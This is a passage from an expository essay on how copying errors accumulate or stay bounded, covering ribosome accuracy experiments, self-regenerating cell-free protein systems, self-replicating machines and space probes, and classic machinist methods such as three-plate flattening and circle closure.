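A rough calculation suggests that g is well below 1 for ribosomes. The proteins of a bacterial ribosome contain about 7,000 amino acids. At Koslover and colleagues' estimated rate of one error per 4,000, a typical ribosome has nearly two wrong amino acids. For g to reach 1, each wrong amino acid would have to add an average of 1/7,000 to the ribosome's error rate, which is more than half the existing rate. Most substitutions surely add much less than that. Also, the part of the ribosome that checks the match between codon and tRNA is RNA, not protein, and *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* (Shcherbakov and colleagues, 2022) puts the error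 rate for making RNA at only one in a million. The calculation leaves out the loading enzymes and EF-Tu, which would raise g somewhat.

### The critical accuracy

With a constant g, a system is either stable or doomed from the start. Geoffrey Hoffmann in 1974, and Thomas Kirkwood and Robin Holliday in 1975, modelled protein synthesis in more detail. Kowald (2016) summarises their main result in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, which applies Orgel's idea to self-copying space probes. If ribosomes are more accurate than a critical level, their error rate converges on a steady value; otherwise, each generation is worse than the last until protein synthesis collapses.

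A much simpler model than theirs is enough to show where a critical level can come from. Suppose that a copier has 100 positions that must all be right. A flawless copier makes one error per 1,000 units. A copier with any fault gets half of its units wrong, but it also works at only 1% of normal speed, so it contributes little to the next generation. If the present error rate is e, a fraction Q = (1 − e)^100 of the new copiers are flawless, and the next error rate is

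(0.001 × Q + 0.5 × 0.01 × (1 − Q)) / (Q + 0.01 × (1 − Q)).

At low error rates this behaves like Orgel's rule with g = 0.5, and the error settles at about 0.23%. The tipping point is at about 1.1%. An error rate of 1% slowly falls back to 0.23%, but a rate of 2% rises to 3.2% in the next generation, then 9.7%, then 50%. By then hardly any flawless copiers are left, and the faulty ones do nearly all the copying.

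As the flawless copiers become less accurate, the steady level and the tipping point move closer together. In this model they meet when a flawless copier makes about one error per 505 units, an accuracy of about 99.8%. Below that accuracy, there is no steady level short of collapse. The critical accuracy also depends on how active the faulty copiers are. If they worked at 5% of normal speed instead of 1%, g would be about 2.5 and the system would collapse even at the flawless copiers' original accuracy. It is therefore safer for a damaged copier to stop working than to keep copying badly.

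*Accuracy of protein biosynthesis* put error rates from yeast, measured in the test tube, into models of this kind. The models predicted a stable organism even though these rates allowed up to five wrong amino acids in a protein of 700. The prediction held only for average error rates, which can be low even if the enzymes reject one particular compound poorly, such as canavanine, which closely resembles arginine.

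### Bacteria given streptomycin

The antibiotic streptomycin makes bacterial ribosomes misread codons, so researchers can use it to test whether extra errors lead to still more errors. Edelmann and Gallant (1977), in *Mistranslation in E. coli*, measured errors in flagellin, the protein that forms a bacterium's whip-like tail. Flagellin normally contains no cysteine, so any cysteine in it is a mistake. They grew *E. coli* with radioactive cysteine, purified the flagellin and found about one cysteine for every 1,700 molecules. Low doses of streptomycin greatly increased the amount of cysteine in the flagellin.

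The errors did not then grow without limit. As Wojtyk and Goldstein recounted in *Clonal selection in cultured human fibroblasts* (1982), Gallant's group found that the error rate under streptomycin could level off at 50 times normal. The bacteria grew more slowly, but no more of them died than usual. A population can have a steady error rate even when g is above 1 if lines with runaway errors keep dying and accurate ones replace them, but that would have caused many extra deaths. So g probably stayed below 1 even at this error rate, in which case any tipping point in *E. coli* is at more than 50 times its normal error rate.

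In 1975 Branscomb and Galas reported that streptomycin made protein synthesis in *E. coli* progressively less accurate, and in 1982 Rosenberger reported that the spread of such errors appeared to kill cells. The first result is consistent with either runaway errors or a rise to a higher but steady error level. The second could mean that enough errors do push cells past a tipping point, but streptomycin can also kill bacteria in other ways. Zheng and colleagues describe the streptomycin tests as largely negative for Orgel's theory.

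Of the misreadings that streptomycin is known to cause, the flagellin test could detect only those of two arginine codons, which can put cysteine into the protein. If other kinds of error do more damage to ribosomes, a 50-fold rise in these misreadings may overstate how much inaccuracy the cells survived.

### The search for rising errors in ageing cells

Human fibroblasts, cells from connective tissue, divide a limited number of times in culture and then stop. If errors in protein synthesis caused this, old cultures should make more errors than young ones. Wojtyk and Goldstein tested this with skin cells from an 11-year-old boy. They broke the cells open and added an artificial messenger RNA made only of the letter U to the extract. Its one codon, UUU, specifies phenylalanine, so they counted any leucine in the product as an error.

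The error rate fell as the culture aged, from 0.27% to 0.025% over 13 tests between the 22nd and 74th doublings. Slower growth did not explain the fall, because young cells were no more accurate when the researchers slowed their growth by withholding nutrients. Errors also did not rise in old cells that had almost stopped dividing when the researchers kept them for another 16 weeks.

To find out why accuracy improved, Wojtyk and Goldstein grew 12 separate cultures, or clones, each from a single cell. None became more accurate. Of the nine they tested more than once, seven kept a fairly constant error rate, and in the other two the rate rose abruptly by a factor of three to five. The original culture had probably improved because accurate lines outgrew inaccurate ones, but the evidence for this was weak. The least accurate clone, with an error rate of 0.40%, grew most vigorously and lasted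 about as long as one with a rate of 0.026%.

These clones are a better test of feedback than the mixed culture because they give selection less variety to act on. With g = 1.5 and half of the ribosomes new after each doubling, an established runaway would multiply errors by about 1.25 per doubling, or almost 15-fold over 12 doublings. No clone showed anything like that. In one of the two that got worse, the error rate rose from 0.045% to 0.25% and was still 0.25% six weeks after the cells stopped dividing, which looks more like a move to a new steady level than a runaway. A gain of exactly 1 would be much harder to exclude, since errors in an old line would rise by only a small percentage in 12 doublings. Survivorship bias is also possible, because only about 2% of the starting cells gave usable clones, and any line in which errors ran away early would have been among the rest.

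Most other searches also found no increase. *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* (Ke and colleagues, 2017) lists tests on an enzyme from the livers of old rats and on ribosomes from ageing mice, but neither showed the predicted decline. Zheng and colleagues caution that the older methods may have missed rare errors, and that a ribosome may not behave in a test tube as it does in a cell. The fibroblast test, for instance, gave error rates about ten times higher than direct measurements on the cells' own proteins, and it detected only the replacement of one amino acid by a similar one.

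Recent work has revived interest in the theory. Martinez-Miguel and colleagues found in *Increased fidelity of protein synthesis extends lifespan* (2021) that more accurate ribosomes made organisms live longer, and Shcherbakov and colleagues found that mice with error-prone ribosomes aged early. A 2025 review, *Error-prone translation as a driver of proteostasis collapse and neurodegeneration*, holds that protein synthesis does become less accurate with age.

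Zheng and colleagues measured error rate and lifespan in 235 strains of yeast. The two were not correlated across all the strains, but among the longest-lived tenth, the more accurate strains tended to live longer (a rank correlation of −0.55). Replacing one gene with another strain's version lowered the error rate by about 8% and lengthened life by about 9%. They explain the lack of an overall correlation by proposing that most strains die of something else first. In simulations illustrating this, they assumed a gain of 1.5 because Orgel's original theory requires a value above 1. With a fresh error of 0.1%, yeast would then reach 6%, the error rate they treat as critical, in about eight generations. Yeast can keep dividing for thousands of generations, so the gain cannot be that high in growing cells, though it might be in the non-dividing cells whose survival they measured.

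These newer results are all compatible with a stable error rate. A steady supply of faulty proteins can shorten life by clumping together or overloading the cell's disposal system, without making the ribosomes any worse. Even a rising error rate could come from damage that accumulates for other reasons. Zheng and colleagues accept that g may be below 1, and suggest that the steady error level might still be too high for lasting health, or that g might rise with age. The first suggestion links errors to ageing without an error catastrophe. The second would still allow a catastrophe, but nobody appears to have measured g in an ageing cell.

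### Cell-free systems that remake their own parts

Biochemists can also build the loop outside a cell. The PURE system is a mixture of purified parts, mostly from *E. coli*, that makes proteins from DNA. It contains ribosomes, tRNAs, small molecules and 36 other proteins, including the 20 loading enzymes. If biochemists add the genes for some of these proteins, the system can make replacements.

Lavickova, Laohakunakorn and Maerkl (2020), in *A partially self-regenerating synthetic cell*, ran the system in chambers of 15 billionths of a litre and replaced a fifth of the liquid every 15 minutes. After four hours, they left one protein out of the fresh liquid. Dilution halved the existing supply every 47 minutes, so protein synthesis could continue only if the system made that protein itself. The system kept up its supply of T7 RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies the genes into RNA, for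 over 25 hours. By then about one in five billion of the original polymerase molecules remained, and the average molecule was about 22 generations removed from the originals. The system could also maintain up to seven loading enzymes at once.

The failures had to do with the amount of gene supplied. One loading enzyme needed its gene at a concentration of 0.1 nanomoles per litre. At half that concentration, the enzyme was diluted faster than it was made, and protein synthesis stopped almost as soon as it did with no gene at all. Too much of the gene was also harmful, because making the enzyme took resources away from everything else.

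Hagino, Masuda and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable regeneration of 20 aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases in a reconstituted system*, extended this to all 20 loading enzymes. They had to redesign the genes, use more active enzymes and balance how much of each enzyme the system made. An announcement from JST, the funding agency, *20 種類の翻訳タンパク質の DNA からの持続的な再生産* (2025), reports that the system kept its original activity through up to 20 rounds in which the researchers transferred part of the mixture to a fresh one without the enzymes.

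Those 20 rounds partly test Orgel's idea, because each generation of loading enzymes supplied the amino acids for the next. If a round is roughly a generation, a gain of 1.2 would have raised loading errors about 225-fold, probably enough to be noticeable. A gain of 1 would have raised them only 21-fold, less than the increase *E. coli* survived under streptomycin. The experiment tracked activity rather than accuracy, so it is evidence against a strong runaway but can't be used to estimate the gain, g.

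tRNAs are another part that the system can now make for itself. Li, Baranwal and Maerkl (2025), in *Continuous in situ synthesis of a complete set of tRNAs*, had it produce all 21 that it needs, and protein synthesis stayed steady for up to 20 hours. These tRNAs lack the chemical modifications that cells add, which is probably one reason they work less well. In a separate test with ready-made tRNAs of this kind, protein output was at best about 12% of what tRNAs from *E. coli* gave.

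The most complete attempt so far is Mottaghi and Maerkl's *PURE makes PURE* (2026). They had the system make all 36 non-ribosome proteins in a single reaction, purified them and used them to assemble a second-generation system, which worked. However, 350 micrograms of protein produced only 28 micrograms of new protein, or 8% of the amount needed to replace the original. Without outside help, a third generation would have less than 1% of the first generation's protein. Each copier leaves only 0.08 successors, so in the terms used earlier for viruses, this is a problem of extinction rather than of errors.

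Poor quality seems to have played a smaller part. When the team made the proteins separately and then combined them, the second-generation system performed about as well as proteins from *E. coli* diluted to the same concentration. EF-Tu was an exception, and was probably less functional when the system made it. Earlier work cited by Mottaghi and Maerkl also found that many proteins made in PURE are cut short because ribosomes fall off before they finish. Some of the 36 proteins may not need to work, since purified ribosomes often carry traces of the loading enzymes.

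Researchers supplied the ribosomes in these experiments ready-made, so errors in ribosomal proteins could not build up from one generation to the next. To close that part of Orgel's loop, a cell-free system would have to make all of its ribosomal proteins and ribosomal RNA, assemble them into working ribosomes, and produce enough to outpace dilution.

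## Self-replicating machines whose errors grow

A factory of self-copying machines would face Orgel's problem with one advantage over a cell. Its instructions would be stored in a computer file, which engineers can already copy almost perfectly. Preserving the accuracy of the machines that carry out those instructions is much harder.

### Protecting the stored description

Suppose the description is one gigabyte long, or 8 billion bits, and the copier gets one bit in a billion wrong. The average copy has eight errors, and only about one copy in 3,000 has none.

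A machine could store three copies of the file and take a majority vote on every bit. The vote goes wrong only if two of the copies have an error in the same place, which has a probability of about

3u² = 3 × 10^−18

per bit. At that rate, about one file in 40 million contains an error. With five copies the probability falls to about 10u³, or one in 10^26. Each further pair of copies takes up no more memory than the last pair but makes errors roughly 300 million times rarer.

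Detecting errors and copying again uses fewer resources. Designers can split the file into a million blocks and store each block with a 256-bit checksum, a number calculated from the block's contents. If a new block does not match its checksum, the machine copies that block again. About eight blocks per file need a second attempt, and the checksums add 3% to the memory. A random error has about one chance in 10^77 of going undetected. The checksums should come from the founder's file, because checksums calculated from a parent's file would match any errors already in it.

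All of this assumes that errors occur independently. A bug in the copying program could damage every copy in the same way, and voting among the copies would not reveal it.

The machinery that reads the file can be digital too. One generation of Norton's self-copying network takes about 96 billion steps, each with up to 471 million sums that noise could disturb. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a tenth of the disturbance that a threshold tolerates, the whole generation runs without error more than 99.9% of the time. This protection ends abruptly, since at a noise level of 0.06 the same calculation allows for about 3,500 errors per generation.

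Alex Ellery, an engineer who is designing machines to copy themselves on the Moon, wants to use error-correcting codes to keep them from evolving. Evolution needs inherited variation, so a machine that copies its description exactly should not evolve. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), Ellery and Eiben proposed giving each machine perhaps five copies of its "genes" and adding several layers of code on top. One layer could be a Reed–Solomon code of the kind spacecraft use, which adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 wrong symbols anywhere in the block. The resources needed rise in proportion to the number of layers, while the error rate falls exponentially.

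Ellery and Eiben describe an error rate of one bit in 10^9 as routine for space systems and one in 10^15 as desirable. Their lunar plan has each machine build two others, which gives about two million machines after 13 generations. If each carried a one-gigabyte description copied at the lower rate, about 16 copies would contain a new error. That supports their admission that codes would slow evolution rather than halt it. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, discuss a useful addition, a checksum that works as an activation key. A machine with an altered description would not build anything, so most of those 16 errors would not be passed on.

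Ellery and Eiben also want external ways to stop the machines, such as withholding salt that has to come from Earth. Another safeguard is a limit on the number of generations. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) models this limit on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which shorten at each division and stop most human cells from dividing more than about 50 times. Cancer cells escape the limit by rebuilding their telomeres, and Ellery found that a machine's generation counter could fail in a similar way.

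### Errors that bypass the description

None of these codes protects the machine's body, which can pass on its own faults, as a lathe with a bent bed does. Freitas and Merkle quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared such a fault to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold without any change in DNA. The example was a lever arm with a defect that does not break it but reappears in every lever arm it helps to make.

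An inherited fault of this kind could in principle let machines evolve even if their files never changed. Freitas and Merkle consider this unlikely to produce better machines. Living things consist of parts that evolved through small random changes, so further small changes often leave them working. Yudkowsky notes that an engineer's design tends to contain precise patterns that break easily, and a random fault is far more likely to spoil such a design than improve it. Gradual deterioration is therefore the more likely danger for most self-copying machines.

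To stop its errors from growing, a machine has to be able to inspect what it builds. Freitas and Merkle point out that von Neumann's cellular design could not read the state of an arbitrary cell it met, so it could not examine another machine to repair it. It also had to assume that its building site was empty, and had no systematic way to check.

### Generation rank

Von Neumann worried that each machine might be simpler than the one that built it. Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy formalized this concern as a theorem in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems* (2011). Their theory applies to anything that might reproduce, and *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (2018) lists robots, microbes and lines of computer code as examples.

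The generation rank of a machine is the number of generations that can follow it if it and its descendants make the best use of available resources. A machine of rank 0 cannot build a working machine. A machine of rank 1 can build one, but its offspring cannot.

A machine of rank 5 cannot have a child of rank 5, because five generations could follow the child, and the parent would then have rank 6. The highest rank among its children is 4, among its grandchildren 3, and so on down to 0. The same argument applies to every finite rank, so a line can avoid this decline only if there is no limit on the number of generations that can follow.

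An imperfect machine can still have an endless line of descendants, because its rank, the number of generations that can follow it, cannot be finite above a certain level. Suppose that only 100 kinds of machine can exist. If 100 generations can follow a founder, the line contains 101 machines, so at least one kind must appear twice. The steps that led from its first appearance to its second can be repeated forever, so any machine whose rank reaches 100 has an unlimited rank. Kabamba and colleagues call the level at which decline becomes avoidable the von Neumann rank threshold. From it they derive the minimum information needed to specify a machine whose descendants do not degenerate, and the minimum length of its description in a given language.

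In this theory, two robot arms built from the same drawing are different machines if one is less accurate, so an arm can lose rank while its blueprint stays intact. The counting argument needs a finite list of machines, but dimensions can vary continuously, so anyone applying it to hardware has to ignore small enough differences. The theory is more useful for exposing a hidden limit than for removing one, because it gives the condition for an endless line of machines but an engineer still has to find a machine that meets it.

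### An arm that builds another arm

Kabamba and colleagues applied the theory to a simulated two-jointed robot arm that moves in a plane. The arm picks up the components of a second arm and puts them in place. Reproduction succeeds if every component is within a set tolerance of its correct position.

Without correction, the arm's geometry could make errors grow with each generation until reproduction failed. When the arm sensed its errors and used feedback to correct them, reproduction kept working. The researchers calculated rank and information thresholds that correctly predicted both outcomes.

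A simplified example with invented numbers shows how geometry can magnify an error. An arm has two half-metre links. To build the next arm, it fits one end of a link onto a motor shaft already in place half a metre away, then swings the other end into position at its full reach of one metre. If the parent's shoulder joint is off by 0.1 milliradians, its hand is off by 0.1 mm. That tilts the half-metre link by 0.2 milliradians, so the child's shoulder error is twice its parent's, which means the error feedback g is 2.

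If the tolerance is 2 mm, the first five arms place the link with errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 mm, and each builds a working successor. The sixth arm is off by 3.2 mm and cannot build one, so the founder has rank 5. Making the founder ten times as accurate would raise its rank only to 8, because the errors would still double with each generation.

Unlike the more accurate founder, a camera on each arm would correct errors in every generation. If the camera removed 90% of the placement error but added an error of 0.05 mm of its own, the gain would fall from 2 to 0.2. The hand's uncorrected error would settle at 0.125 mm, the link would end up about 0.06 mm from its correct position, and the line could continue indefinitely.

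This works only if the camera's error does not grow. If each arm also had to build and align the next arm's camera, camera errors could accumulate as the joint errors did.

### Kowald's space probes

Kowald used the same kind of decline to answer a question about the galaxy. A probe that travelled to another star, built copies of itself and sent them on could fill the galaxy in a few million years. No one has found such a probe in the solar system, including on the two largest objects in the asteroid belt, Vesta and Ceres, which NASA's Dawn spacecraft had visited. Kowald's explanation has five steps:

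1. Machines cut, weld and assemble with limited accuracy, so a probe's faults can make its offspring worse even if no bit in its computer changes.
2. A sufficiently accurate probe could avoid the decline, as cells do, so endless copying is possible in principle.
3. The builders have limited lifetimes and resources. Distant stars are less of a military threat, add less to science and take millennia to reach, so builders have little reason to pay for endless copying.
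4. They do have a reason to want quick copying. A somewhat less accurate probe would reject fewer parts, need fewer checks and carry less equipment. The accuracy that gives the fastest copying therefore lies below the level needed to avoid the decline.
5. Every civilisation faces the same choice, so each ends up with a small sphere of probes around its home, and Earth is probably outside all of them.

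A toy model illustrates the decline. After n generations a probe retains a fraction S of its original function, and the time T it needs to build a copy rises as S falls:

S = 0.95^n

T = 425/(S − 0.1) years.

Each generation loses 5% of the function it inherits, and building stops altogether once S falls to 10%.

| Generation | Function left | Years to build a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 |
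| 10 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,700 |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 |

Kowald assumed that stars are five light-years apart and that each trip takes 500 years. Copying slows from the start: the second generation takes 530 years instead of 500, and the 45th generation falls below the limit. The probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000, and they never get beyond 225 light-years. Without the decline, they would get that far in 45,000 years.

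### What happens if the probes correct some errors

Under this equation, S eventually reaches 10% no matter what fraction of its function a probe loses each generation, and a smaller loss only delays the collapse. At a loss of 1% per generation, the line lasts about 229 generations. Kowald accepts that the model predicts a breakdown for every permitted value, but defends it as a description of what happens to probes whose designers have already chosen low accuracy.

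The model is also milder than Orgel's runaway. In terms of lost function, it is

next loss = 0.05 + 0.95 × present loss,

which is Orgel's rule with g = 0.95. The loss grows more slowly each time and approaches a final level, but that level is 100%. So the probes die of steady wear, although Kowald calls it an error catastrophe.

A modest correction keeps the line from ever failing. If each probe restores a fifth of its lost function before it starts to build, the gain falls to 0.76, the loss that remains after the repair settles at 17%, and the time to build a copy levels off at about 580 years.

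Restoring function would take time, and Kowald's fourth step depends on how much. Over the first five generations, correction would save so little time that designers in a hurry should reject it if it lengthened each build by more than about 7%. Over ten generations they could accept 21%, and over 20 generations about 69%. Speed and lasting accuracy therefore conflict only for designers who look only a few generations ahead. The argument is consistent on its own assumptions, because Kowald's designers would live for at most a few millennia and each generation would take 500 years of building and 500 years of travel.

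Kowald's argument is weaker as a claim about every civilisation, because a single one that cared about the distant future, or made accurate probes for some other reason, could fill the galaxy. Kowald also offers only a sketched curve, with no measurements, to support the claim that copying is fastest below the critical accuracy. Bacteria are under strong pressure to copy themselves quickly, yet their ribosomes appear to be accurate enough to avoid a runaway accumulation of errors. The comparison is imperfect, because natural selection eliminates bacterial lines that decline after 50 generations, whereas a probe's designer might never see the decline.

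Other obstacles might stop the probes before accumulated errors do. In *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026) argues that the hardest problem is making every part from raw asteroid material. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a machine could make 90% to 96% of its own components, but the rest include semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors, which also matter most for accuracy. A probe that copied its own bearings and sensors would have to keep them accurate too, whereas parts shipped from home would not inherit its faults.

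### Whether an industry on Earth would choose speed

Kowald's reasons for ignoring distant generations mostly don't apply on Earth. If a machine takes a year to build its successor, the tenth generation arrives in a decade, well within the planning period of a company or a government, so the owners would suffer from the decline themselves.

Unlike a probe at another star, which nobody can recall, a machine in a factory can be corrected. A supervisor can measure it, compare it with an older one that is still accurate, and buy a replacement for a worn part. The supervisor can also reverse an early decision to save time on checking.

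Kowald's logic could still partly apply under competition. In the toy model, the fifth generation builds only 26% more slowly than the first. A company racing a rival to expand over five years might accept that slowdown and plan to recalibrate afterwards. This would be a reasonable gamble if accurate instruments remained available and the faults slowed building rather than causing hidden defects in thousands of machines. Companies might therefore favour speed for a few generations, but a supervised industry would have little reason to let the decline continue until collapse.

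### Generations counted in real machines

Physical self-copiers have so far assembled ready-made parts or made only some of their own, and few have gone past one or two generations. The best-documented decline happened in xenobots, small clusters of living frog cells. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) took stem cells from frog embryos and let them form spheres of about 3,000 cells, which grew beating hairs and swam. They put 12 spheres in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. The swimming spheres pushed loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could grow into new swimming spheres within five days. Loose cells left alone in a dish formed no new spheres.

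The researchers moved the offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells and repeated the process. In four of five trials the line lasted one generation, and in the fifth it lasted two. The offspring became smaller and fewer each time, until they were too small to swim. The cells' genes were unmodified, so the lines ended because of a weakness inherited through the body, with small parents making small piles of cells.

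To make the lines last longer, the team used an evolutionary algorithm to search for better body shapes in a simulator, then cut real clusters into the best practical shape, a thick C. These parents made larger offspring, and their lines lasted three generations on average and four at most. Tripling the density of loose cells did not noticeably enlarge the offspring of ordinary spheres.

The C-shaped parents produced ordinary spheres, so the shape was not inherited. It gave the line a better start, like the more accurate founder in the robot arm example, but the shrinking continued. Across all eight trials, the size of the first offspring correlated strongly with the number of generations (0.93). Blackiston told IEEE EMBS, an engineering society, that the offspring of ordinary spheres shrank only because of the conditions the team had chosen. If so, other conditions might stop the decline,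 but the team did not find any in these experiments.

Some self-copying machines check their parts as they go. In *Machines making other machines*, Levine (2005) describes blocks built at MIT that join at random and then copy any correct structure that appears. A small set of rules detects and removes wrongly attached blocks, so copying can continue despite the random motion. The choice of block is discrete, like the choice of a DNA letter.

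A 3D printer has to control continuous dimensions. RepRap is an open-source printer that makes many of its own plastic parts, which people then assemble. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) report in *RepRap* that the first RepRap to be copied had parts made on a commercial printer. In 2008 it printed the plastic parts for a child machine, which worked as well as its parent and matched it within tolerance. On 29 May that year, the child finished its first product, a belt tensioner for a grandchild.

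Jones and colleagues concluded that RepRap is "not subject to degeneracy", and Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, also took the child's successful part as showing this. One part is weak evidence, because it took 20 minutes to print, while a complete set would take roughly 60 to 80 hours at the machine's stated speed. A slow decline over many generations would also not have shown up in a single child.

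The later spread of the printers does not settle the matter. Four RepRaps existed at the start of 2008, and Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 RepRaps and related machines two and a half years later. That is about ten doublings, but many of the machines had parts made on commercial printers or on simpler machines that could not copy themselves. Nobody knows how many generations the longest line had reached.

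The way people build RepRap is a better reason to expect it to keep its accuracy. The printer makes 48% of its own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. The motors, steel rods and electronics come from outside, so they do not inherit the parent's errors. The person assembling a child machine also uses screws and other adjusters built into the design to make it as accurate as its parent. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the measuring instrument, usually digital callipers, which are not made by a RepRap.

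## How a machine can build one more accurate than itself

A RepRap's builder can adjust it to be as accurate as its parent, but a common engineering rule suggests that it could not be more accurate. Engineers call machine tools, such as lathes, milling machines and grinders, mother machines because they cut the parts of other machines, including other machine tools. Kakinuma, in *The Mother Machine*, an article from Keio University in Japan, gives the rule, known as the copying principle, that a part is never more precise than the machine that cut it.

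If this held from each generation of machines to the next, the error feedback g would never be below 1, so errors would keep growing.

Halsey (1914), in *Precision Work and Workmanship*, a chapter of a machine-shop textbook, describes how accuracy declines when machines make parts for one another in a loop. A dividing head turns a gear blank in equal steps while a cutter makes the teeth. It contains a worm (a short screw), a wheel that the worm turns, and a plate of evenly spaced holes that sets the size of each step. All three have small errors, which combine differently from tooth to tooth, and at some tooth the three largest add up. The finished gears go into a lathe, where they drive the lead screw, the long screw that moves the cutting tool. A screw cut on this lathe has the errors of both the lead screw and the gears. If it becomes the next worm in the dividing head, it makes worse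 gears, which make a worse worm, and so on. The workpiece also bends under the cutter and warps as it heats up, which adds new errors each time.

Halsey's loop shrinks the gear's errors before they reach the next worm. Suppose a tooth is 10 micrometres out of place on a gear with a radius of 50 mm. The gear then turns the lead screw too far by 0.2 thousandths of a radian. If the screw moves the tool 6 mm per turn, the tool is off by only 0.2 micrometres. The error has shrunk about 50-fold, so g for this loop is far below 1. Errors accumulate much faster if each new screw replaces the lathe's lead screw, because the tool reproduces the lead screw's errors at full size. Then g is 1, and if each copying adds 2 micrometres in the same direction, the tenth copy is 20 micrometres worse than the original.

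The first accurate lead screw had to be made without copying another accurate screw. Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay*, a reprint from a 1916 history of toolmaking, describes how the London engineer Maudslay made one shortly before 1800. He pressed a hardened knife at a slant against a turning cylinder of soft metal or wood. The knife's angle set how far the cylinder moved along with each turn, and therefore the spacing of the thread, which a second tool cut. Maudslay made hundreds of screws this way and used the best of them to build his first screw-cutting lathe. On later lathes he cut a screw with 50 threads to the inch and fitted it with a foot-long nut that engaged 600 threads at once. If the threads' errors were independent, averaging over that many threads would reduce their effect about 24-fold, but it would not correct a gradual stretch along the whole screw.

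### Three plates and a pot of paint

Selecting and averaging can improve on the parent machine's accuracy, but they do not show how accurate the result is. Halsey's remedy was "precision workmanship", which he defined as highly accurate work done by methods that do not rely on the accuracy of earlier similar work. The most basic of these methods makes a flat surface.

A worker smears paint on one iron plate and rubs a second plate against it. The paint marks the second plate's high spots, and the worker scrapes them down. After many rounds the plates touch all over, but they are almost certainly not flat, because a slightly domed plate fits perfectly into a slightly hollow one.

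A third plate reveals the error. Let a, b and c be the height of each plate's centre above its rim, so that a dome is positive and a hollow is negative. Two plates fit when their heights add up to zero. If every pair fits, then

a + b = 0, a + c = 0 and b + c = 0,

and the only solution is a = b = c = 0. To get there, the worker repeats a cycle. Suppose plate A starts with a dome of 10 micrometres.

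1. The worker scrapes B to fit A, which leaves B hollow by 10 micrometres.
2. The worker scrapes C to fit A without touching A, so C is also hollow by 10.
3. B and C go together. They touch only at their rims, with a gap of 20 micrometres in the middle, twice the error of either plate.
4. The worker scrapes both rims as equally as possible. If 11 micrometres come off B and 9 off C, then B has a dome of 1 and C a hollow of 1, and they fit.

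The error is now a tenth of what it was, and the next cycle starts by fitting A to C. The final accuracy depends on the worker's care and on how small a gap the paint can reveal, not on any earlier plate. Halsey thought the job would go as well in the wilderness as in the best machine shop in the world.

For the method to work, each plate must rest on exactly three points, because an uneven bench would bend a plate supported at more than three. The worker must also test the plates with one of them turned 90 degrees, because three plates with the same slight twist, like a propeller blade's, fit one another until one is turned.

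Halsey credited the method to Joseph Whitworth, who published it in 1840. But the engineer James Nasmyth, who had also worked for Maudslay, remembered plates being made in threes in Maudslay's shop and thought the method was already very old.

Most surface plates are copies of an original set. Halsey allowed any number of copies, provided that someone occasionally tested the originals against one another and corrected them. Makers of planing machines used such standards to scrape the sliding surfaces of each new planer, so every planer was one step away from an original, however many the factory had built before it. If each planer had cut the sliding surfaces of the next, each would have been one step further from the original than the last.

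### Closing the circle

The angles around a point always add up to 360 degrees, and so do the corners of a four-sided plate. This gives a simple, natural check for a square, the workshop tool for checking right angles. Suppose the square is really 90.01 degrees. If a worker trims three corners of a metal plate to fit it, each will be 90.01 degrees, leaving 89.97 for the fourth. The square will differ from that corner by 0.04 degrees, four times its own error.

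The same check can divide a circle into many equal parts. Halsey describes a machine by Professor Rogers at Cornell University whose arm swings back and forth between two stops. An electromagnet on the arm grips a wheel on the forward swing and releases it on the return, while a fixed magnet holds the wheel still. The operator moves one stop until the planned number of steps brings the wheel back exactly to its starting point. If the wheel takes 360 steps and each is one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) too long, the wheel ends a tenth of a degree past its starting point. After ten turns, it is one degree past. The machine can therefore start with the wrong step size, as long as every step is the same.

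Estler (1998), in *Uncertainty Analysis for Angle Calibrations Using Circle Closure*, works out the modern version, which measures the divisions of an existing circle. The operator compares each of the n segments with one reference angle, such as the angle between two mirrors fixed together. Nobody needs to know the size of the reference angle. Let aᵢ be the error of segment i, x the error of the reference, and mᵢ the measured difference between them:

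mᵢ = aᵢ − x.

These are n equations with n + 1 unknowns. The missing equation comes from the circle, because the errors of its segments must add up to zero. Adding up all the differences therefore gives

x = −(m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)/n.

For example, a circle with four nominal right angles might give differences of −2, −6, −9 and −3 arcseconds. They add up to −20, so the reference is 5 arcseconds too large. Adding 5 to each difference gives the errors of the segments: +3, −1, −4 and +2.

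If each comparison has an uncertainty of one arcsecond, the uncertainty is 0.5 arcseconds for the reference, because all four comparisons involve it, and 0.87 arcseconds for each segment. Comparing two unknown circles in every combination is more accurate. With two 12-position tables, this takes 144 comparisons and reduces each segment's uncertainty to 0.28 arcseconds.

The instrument that reads the small differences still needs calibration, because a 1% error in its scale makes every result 1% off. For an error of 4 arcseconds, that is only 0.04 arcseconds, so the instrument can have a much larger percentage error than the circle it checks.

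Closure can also correct a part as a machine makes it. To make an accurate worm wheel, a worker builds the rim as two rings, one on top of the other, and cuts teeth across both. The worker then gives one ring a half turn, so that any uneven spacing makes the teeth of the two rings mismatch. Next, the worker disconnects the gearing that turned the wheel and runs the cutter again. The teeth are now free to settle into the cutter, which shaves metal from the mismatched sides. The worker repeats the turning and cutting until the rings match in every position. The finished wheel can be more accurate than the gearing that first spaced its teeth, because the later cuts correct the wheel by comparing it with itself. Halsey was certain that the wheel of a gear-cutting machine in use by 1857 was made this way.

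### Turning a part round

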